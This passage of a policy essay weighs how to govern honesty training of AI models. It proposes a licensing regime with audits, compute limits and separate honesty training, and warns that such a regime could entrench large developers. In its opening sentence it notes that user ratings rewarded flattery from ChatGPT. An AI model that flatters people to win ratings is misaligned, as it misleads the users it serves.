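Human feedback isn't always better for honesty either, since ChatGPT's user ratings rewarded flattery. Trained fact-checkers do better, but they are too expensive for many large training runs. A more useful version would also permit answer keys and ordinary programs, which would protect the main form of RLCR. It would still rule out confessions at the scale OpenAI wants, because people would have to read and judge each one.

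### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a regulator would approve particular projects and attach conditions. The pathogen policy already contains much of what this would require: written statements, independent review, random audits, a duty to stop, and penalties large enough to deter violations. Reviewers could weigh the expected gain in honesty against the risk of a capability gain, so a developer wouldn't have to deny wanting a better product. They could also limit computation, as the chemical weapons treaty limits quantities of chemicals, and require the developer to train honesty separately from everything else.

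Licensing would work only if the reviewers had access to private training data and rewards, and enough expertise to notice when an honesty reward was really an accuracy reward. Few people have that expertise, and many of them work for the companies that would apply for licenses.

Licensing could also entrench those companies. In Goldman's report, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised this objection to the Fable limits. Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. A licensing body that approved only a few large developers could have the same effect. It could partly avoid this by giving academic groups a simpler route for small experiments and by requiring license holders to publish how their honesty training affected capability.
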